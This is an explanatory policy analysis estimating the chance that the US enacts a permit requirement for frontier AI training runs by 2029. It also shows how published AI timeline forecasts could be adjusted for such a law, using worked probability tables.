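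The proposed ban on recursive self-improvement brings mainstream Democrats closer to controlling training than their other plans do, because it regulates how companies develop models. An agency could enforce it by punishing violations after the fact or by asking companies to show in advance how much of a run AI systems will direct. The second approach would amount to a training permit. A bill could plausibly start with the first approach and move to the second in committee, but nobody in the leadership race appears to have proposed such a permit.

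Further left, the demands are much stronger. Rep. Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI development to top the party's agenda on "day one". Sanders and Sen. Elissa Slotkin have also called for a pause, and both support Van Hollen. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Slotkin wants a congressional committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That precedent is relevant to permits because the atomic energy committee helped write the 1954 law under which private reactors receive construction permits.

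The caucus in Newsweek's headline is more typical of the political center. Two House Democrats and a Republican founded it, and one of them, George Whitesides, calls doing nothing or banning AI a false choice.

### The votes

Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A president who holds both views might sign a bill for voluntary testing or light audits, but he seems unlikely to sign one that lets officials refuse a training run.

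Supporters of a permit would have three ways through Congress:

- **An ordinary bill.** Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. If Democrats hold 56 seats, the most Hickenlooper thought possible, they need four Republicans to pass a bill and 11 to reach the 67 votes that override a veto when every senator votes. The House would also need a two-thirds majority. Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes in US history.
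- **A budget bill.** The Senate can pass certain budget measures with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A fee on applicants might qualify. A ban on training without approval almost certainly wouldn't, and Trump could veto the bill in any case.
- **A bill that has to pass.** Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to insert AI rules into the routine bills that Congress passes every year. Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him, the only override of his first term. But that bill had large majorities in both parties before he objected. A training permit attached to the next one could cost it those majorities.

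Democrats could also vote to abolish the 60-vote rule, but that would help them little while Trump is president, because overriding a veto takes even more votes.

Competition with China affects Republican votes most, but it also divides Democrats. Critics of a pause say it would let China take the lead, and their argument is credible because Chinese models trail American ones by only three to eight months. Unless China adopts the same rule, supporters of a permit must persuade senators to accept a definite delay at home in return for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure.

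### What the polls ask

Polls show strong support for regulation in general. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and Reuters found in October that most voters want the government to write new regulations.

Neither result is strong evidence of public support for permits. A "guardrail" could be anything from a published safety plan to a ban, and Trump himself has endorsed the word. Two other polls are more relevant. In January 2023, just over half of Americans told Monmouth University that they favored having a federal agency regulate AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

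The second question is about development, so it's closer to a training permit. But the 64% includes both people who want proof first and people who want no such system. The institute also campaigns for strict rules. Neither question included a drawback, such as a two-month delay or a smaller lead over China. Support would probably fall if one were included, though it might still be a majority.

Even if a solid majority of voters favors approval rules, that may not change many votes in Congress. Those voters may rank the rules well below prices or health care, while the companies affected care a great deal. The outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie thinks those companies' money will decide the matter, and said Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it".

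### Where the companies stand

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed something close to a permit when he told the Senate that a new agency should license work above a certain scale of capabilities. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's 2026 blueprint falls between these positions, with a mandatory evaluation that can't block a release.

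Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge prohibit a model only when a disaster was imminent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable and "truly global", including China, but considered such a pause unlikely. He otherwise wants American companies to "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation", while export controls and better security slow China down. That regulation could include training permits, but Amodei doesn't appear to have proposed them.

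Companies have a reason to accept some federal law because it could replace state laws. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would both impose federal rules in exchange for replacing state ones. But a permit requirement would be much more burdensome than most state laws, which only require companies to publish and report information. Developers' support for legislation in general is therefore poor evidence that they would accept a requirement to get approval before training.

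### Europe, Britain and China

None of the three appears close to requiring approval before training.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of the largest models, and from August 2026 it lets the Commission order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to train or release a model.

Britain's Labour Party promised in 2024 to bring in binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government then repeatedly postponed a bill. The AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' agreement, but has no power to stop a training run.

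China's 2023 rules require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion. But the rules exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Under a Chinese standard, companies are also supposed to sample each source of training data before using it, and to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Companies apply this test themselves, so it is closer to SB 1047 than to a permit. The Chinese government could stop a domestic training run informally, so the lack of a formal permit is weaker evidence of limited control than it would be in Europe.

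### An estimate from base rates

This section estimates the chance that, by January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends, the United States will have a federal law barring developers from starting a training run above a stated size without government approval. A company charter like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill would count.

Around 2% of the bills introduced in Congress become law. For AI bills affecting private companies, apparently at the state level, the rate in 2025 was 9.5%, according to a Future of Privacy Forum report cited by Pluribus News. Neither rate applies directly to training permits, because members of Congress often introduce several versions of the same idea, only one of which can pass, and most AI bills that became law required much less than a permit. A better approach is to estimate first whether Congress will pass any binding law on frontier AI, and then whether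 that law would require permits for training.

A disaster would change both answers, so the estimate treats that case separately. "Disaster" here means an event serious enough to make many Republicans, and perhaps the president, drop their objections.

| | No such disaster | A disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case by January 2029 | 85% | 15% |
| Chance that Congress enacts a binding frontier AI law | 35% | 70% |
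| Chance that the law requires approval to train | 3% | 20% |
| Product | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The total is about 3%. Every input is a judgment, and some are little better than guesses. The 35% is well above the base rates because several bills have sponsors in both parties and companies want a national standard. It isn't higher because Trump could veto the result and the Senate talks stalled even when his own party ran them. Mills, who told Reuters that "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", would probably choose a higher figure. The 3% is low because no proposal with Republican support includes a permit.

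The 20% chance that a law passed after a disaster would require a permit matters most. A disaster can lead to rules of this kind, as when Congress gave the FDA much stronger approval powers after thalidomide. But legislators in a hurry tend to use bills that are already drafted, and the ones they have negotiated most carefully contain emergency orders and release blocks. If a disaster had a 30% chance and 40% of the resulting laws required a permit, the total would rise to about 9%. If those figures were 5% and 10%, the total would be slightly above 1%.

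A law giving the government the lesser power to suspend or block a frontier model is much more likely than one requiring training permits. If 40% of the laws passed without a disaster and 70% of those passed after one included this power, the same calculation would give a probability of about 19%.

The next presidential term begins on January 20, 2029, 17 days after the forecast ends. A president who favored permits would remove the threat of a veto, but supporters would still need 60 votes in the Senate or a majority willing to abolish the 60-vote requirement.

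## How timeline forecasts account for training permits

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a milestone, such as replacing a company's human researchers. Most published forecasts leave out training permits, either by stated assumption or because the model behind them doesn't include regulation. The omission makes little difference if the forecast date is 2027, because a federal permit requirement is unlikely to exist by then, but it matters more if the date is in the 2030s.

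A conditional forecast estimates when AI will reach a milestone if some assumption holds, such as that no major regulation slows developers down. An unconditional forecast also accounts for possible new laws, weighted by how likely they are. If a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 without regulation, their unconditional estimate is usually somewhat lower.

A legislator deciding whether to require permits needs a conditional forecast. An unconditional forecast might show AI arriving late only because forecasters expect a strict law, and a legislator reassured by that date might see no need to pass one. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) deliberately leaves out any policy intervention by that government, which suits a document meant to help officials choose policies. A student choosing a career can't control what Congress does, so an unconditional forecast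 is more useful to them.

### What the published forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, states its assumption about a slowdown most clearly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

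The AI Futures Project adopted this kind of condition only in August 2026, when it decided to forecast what would happen with "things going as fast as is technically feasible". It considered this more informative than estimating the chances of various slowdowns. Its earlier documentation implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none, so it is unclear how much regulation the older dates account for. The November wording is slightly looser than the August wording. A 60-day review might not count as a "substantial" slowdown, in which case the 2027 forecast would still apply under a permit system.

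Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger thezvi, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows AI down, he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He says the dates would be later if AI companies or governments acted together to limit the pace.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the AI Futures Project's best-known work, is a detailed story about the next few years, with one ending in which AI development slows and another in which companies keep racing. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they tried to depict the government involvement they considered most likely. Such a story can leave out a permit law even if its writers think the law has a 15% chance, because the most likely course of events doesn't include it. The same limitation applies to the story's dates,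 since its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year but their median dates were somewhat later.

The group has also used its model to study regulation. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it tested two policies:

- Companies would have to spend 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable.
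- Companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

Neither policy is a training permit, but the model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, so a modeler could probably represent a permit by starting that training later.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extends current trends and forecasts that they will mostly continue, with the largest models using about 10^29 operations by 2030. A 60-day lag would lower that figure to about 7.7 × 10^28. Uncertainty about the trend matters more, since fourfold and fivefold yearly growth produce results 2.4 times apart after four years. The report names "tight regulation" as one of the most credible reasons the trends might change, but its summary gives no probability for this.

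Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), calculates how investment in AI leads to automation and growth, but it doesn't include training permits. The paper suggests adding regulation to a later version, but its examples are rules that would stop AI from replacing lawyers or judges, which restrict the use of AI rather than its training. The model also assumes a single planner who invests for everyone's benefit, so it can't show competing companies hurrying to train before a law takes effect. Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts" rather than its own predictions.

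*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is an older and very influential forecast. It estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. The median date was 2052, with a range from 2036 to 2100. This forecast, too, did not try to model "exogenous events halting the normal progress of AI research". A permit requirement could prevent a company from using the necessary computing even if it could afford it.

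Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks when developers will build, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Forecasters should allow for regulation, because the question is about when this will actually happen. But the published median doesn't show how much they allowed for it, or whether they considered permits.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked AI researchers to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which seems to rule out a ban but perhaps not a two-month review. A March 2026 survey that Tetlock (2026) co-wrote asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast AI's effect on the US economy, including some forecasts conditional on rapid AI progress. For those conditional forecasts, respondents didn't need to consider whether a law would slow AI down, because the condition already specified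 the pace.

### Adding a permit to a forecast

The simplest way to convert a conditional forecast into one that includes permits is:

change in the mean date = chance that a permit is in force in time × delay it would cause

"In time" means before a developer starts the run that would reach the milestone. A law that Congress has passed doesn't count until it applies to training runs.

To illustrate with round numbers, a 15% chance of a two-year delay would move the mean date by 0.3 years, or about three and a half months. With the earlier estimate of a 3% chance of enactment by January 2029, a 60-day delay would move the mean by about two days, and a two-year delay by about three weeks.

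AI would arrive either on the original date or two years later, which the mean does not show. The effect on the median and the late tail depends on how spread out the original forecast is. The table compares a forecast that spreads the probability of AI's arrival evenly over 2027 with one that spreads it evenly from 2027 to 2036.

| Effect of a 15% chance of a two-year delay | Forecast of 2027 | Forecast of 2027 to 2036 |
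|---|---|---|
| Mean date | 3.6 months later | 3.6 months later |
| Median date | 1 month later | 3.6 months later |
| Date by which AI has a 90% chance of arriving | 17 months later | 3.6 months later |

In the narrow forecast, the permit barely changes the median but moves the 90% date from November 2027 to about the end of April 2029, so a forecaster who published only the median would miss most of the effect. In the wide forecast, the uncertainty was already much greater than two years, so the permit moves all three dates equally.

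### More time to legislate

This calculation wrongly gives a permit the same chance whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2036, because Congress and a new agency need time to act. According to a page about the wargames that accompany *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project considers major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer.

A better method uses a separate probability for each arrival date. The probabilities below are invented, but they average about the same 15%.

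| When AI would arrive without a permit | Chance of this date | Chance that a permit is in force in time | Average delay, if a permit adds two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 40% | 1% | 1 week |
| End of 2030 | 30% | 10% | 2.4 months |
| End of 2036 | 30% | 40% | 9.6 months |
| **All dates** | **100%** | **15%** | **3.7 months** |

The average shift is almost unchanged, but nearly all of it now comes from the later dates. The chance that AI arrives after 2027 rises only from 60% to 60.4%, while the chance that it arrives after 2036 rises from zero to 12%. A forecaster who applied the 10% chance for the median date, 2030, to the whole forecast would get a shift of 2.4 months, about a third too small.

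Real forecasts often have a long tail of late dates, partly because, as the AI Futures Project notes, growth in computing power and research staff should slow in later years. In August, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gave a 20% chance that an AI able to replace a company's software engineers would arrive after January 2035. The group has since shortened its forecasts, so that tail is probably thinner now, but a permit would have its largest effect on what remains of it.

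Whether a late arrival makes a permit more likely depends on why AI is late. If progress has stalled, voters and legislators may lose interest, and the 40% in the table would be too high. That figure is more plausible if AI keeps improving visibly but takes longer than expected to reach the milestone.

### Incidents change the law as well as its chances

A serious AI incident would make a permit law more likely and probably stricter. Multiplying the average chance of such a law by the average delay it would cause leaves out this connection.

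The earlier enactment estimate gave a permit law about a 1% chance by January 2029 without a disaster and 14% with one, and put the chance of a disaster at 15%. Suppose that an ordinary law would delay AI by 60 days, that a law passed after a disaster would delay it by two years, and that the milestone is due soon after the law takes effect. The average delay is then:

(85% × 1% × 60 days) + (15% × 14% × 730 days) ≈ 16 days

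About 15 of the 16 days come from the disaster case. Multiplying the overall 3% chance by the average delay across both cases (about 160 days) would give only five days.

An incident could also lead the government to take over AI development instead of licensing it. In the workshop behind *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, six professional forecasters and five policy experts estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Their central estimate was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The government would decide when to start and stop training in such a project, so a permit would add little.

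### Hurrying before a law takes effect

Developers who expected a permit requirement would have a reason to train early. The 2024 Act, for example, exempted systems that already existed. The AI Futures Project warns that companies facing a pause might generate training data in advance.

Developers can speed up in response to a proposed permit law even if it never passes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious attempt to pass such a law, half of these attempts succeed, and developers respond to every attempt by reaching the milestone two months sooner. Their response moves the mean date forward by 18 days. If the permit adds 60 days, it moves the mean date back by nine days, so the milestone arrives nine days earlier on average. If the permit adds two years, the milestone arrives about three months later on average.

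A company can't start a training run much earlier to avoid a permit requirement, because it has to use the chips and methods it already has. Starting early also means a smaller run or a less refined design, and the forecast milestone may need a larger run than the company can manage before the requirement takes effect. Legislators could reduce the incentive to start early by applying the requirement to runs already under way, or by making the law take effect soon after it passes. But if the law takes effect before the agency can review applications, it temporarily bans the runs it covers.

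### Developers outside the law

A national permit requirement can delay when a milestone is first reached anywhere in the world only until a developer not covered by the law reaches it. Chinese developers are only months behind, but the AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because they would have less to copy. It concludes that US measures alone can cause a delay of "at most a year or so".

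If Chinese developers could catch up in about a year, a two-year American delay would move the worldwide date by only about one year, so a 15% chance of it would shift the mean by 0.15 years instead of 0.3. A 60-day delay is shorter than the catch-up time, so it would still move the worldwide date by the full 60 days. The US government might also relax the permit if Chinese developers came close, which would shorten the delay for American companies too.

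The group thinks an international agreement could delay AI by years or even decades. A 2% chance of an agreement that caused a ten-year delay would make the mean date 0.2 years later, a larger shift than a 15% chance of the American permit would cause.

### The input that matters most

Doubling either the chance that a permit requirement is in force in time or the delay it causes doubles the shift in the mean date. The chance is more uncertain than the delay. In the example with three arrival dates, the chance ranges from 1% to 40%, a factor of 40, while the delay ranges from 60 days to two years, a factor of 12. The chance therefore affects the result most, and it depends mainly on when AI would arrive without a permit requirement. However, if companies can obtain a permit early enough to avoid any delay, the chance that the requirement becomes law doesn't affect the forecast.

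New evidence about AI progress can change the estimated effect of a permit more than news from Congress does. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between January and April 2026. That change is at least four times the 0.3-year shift from the permit. The earlier date also gives Congress over a year less to pass a permit requirement.
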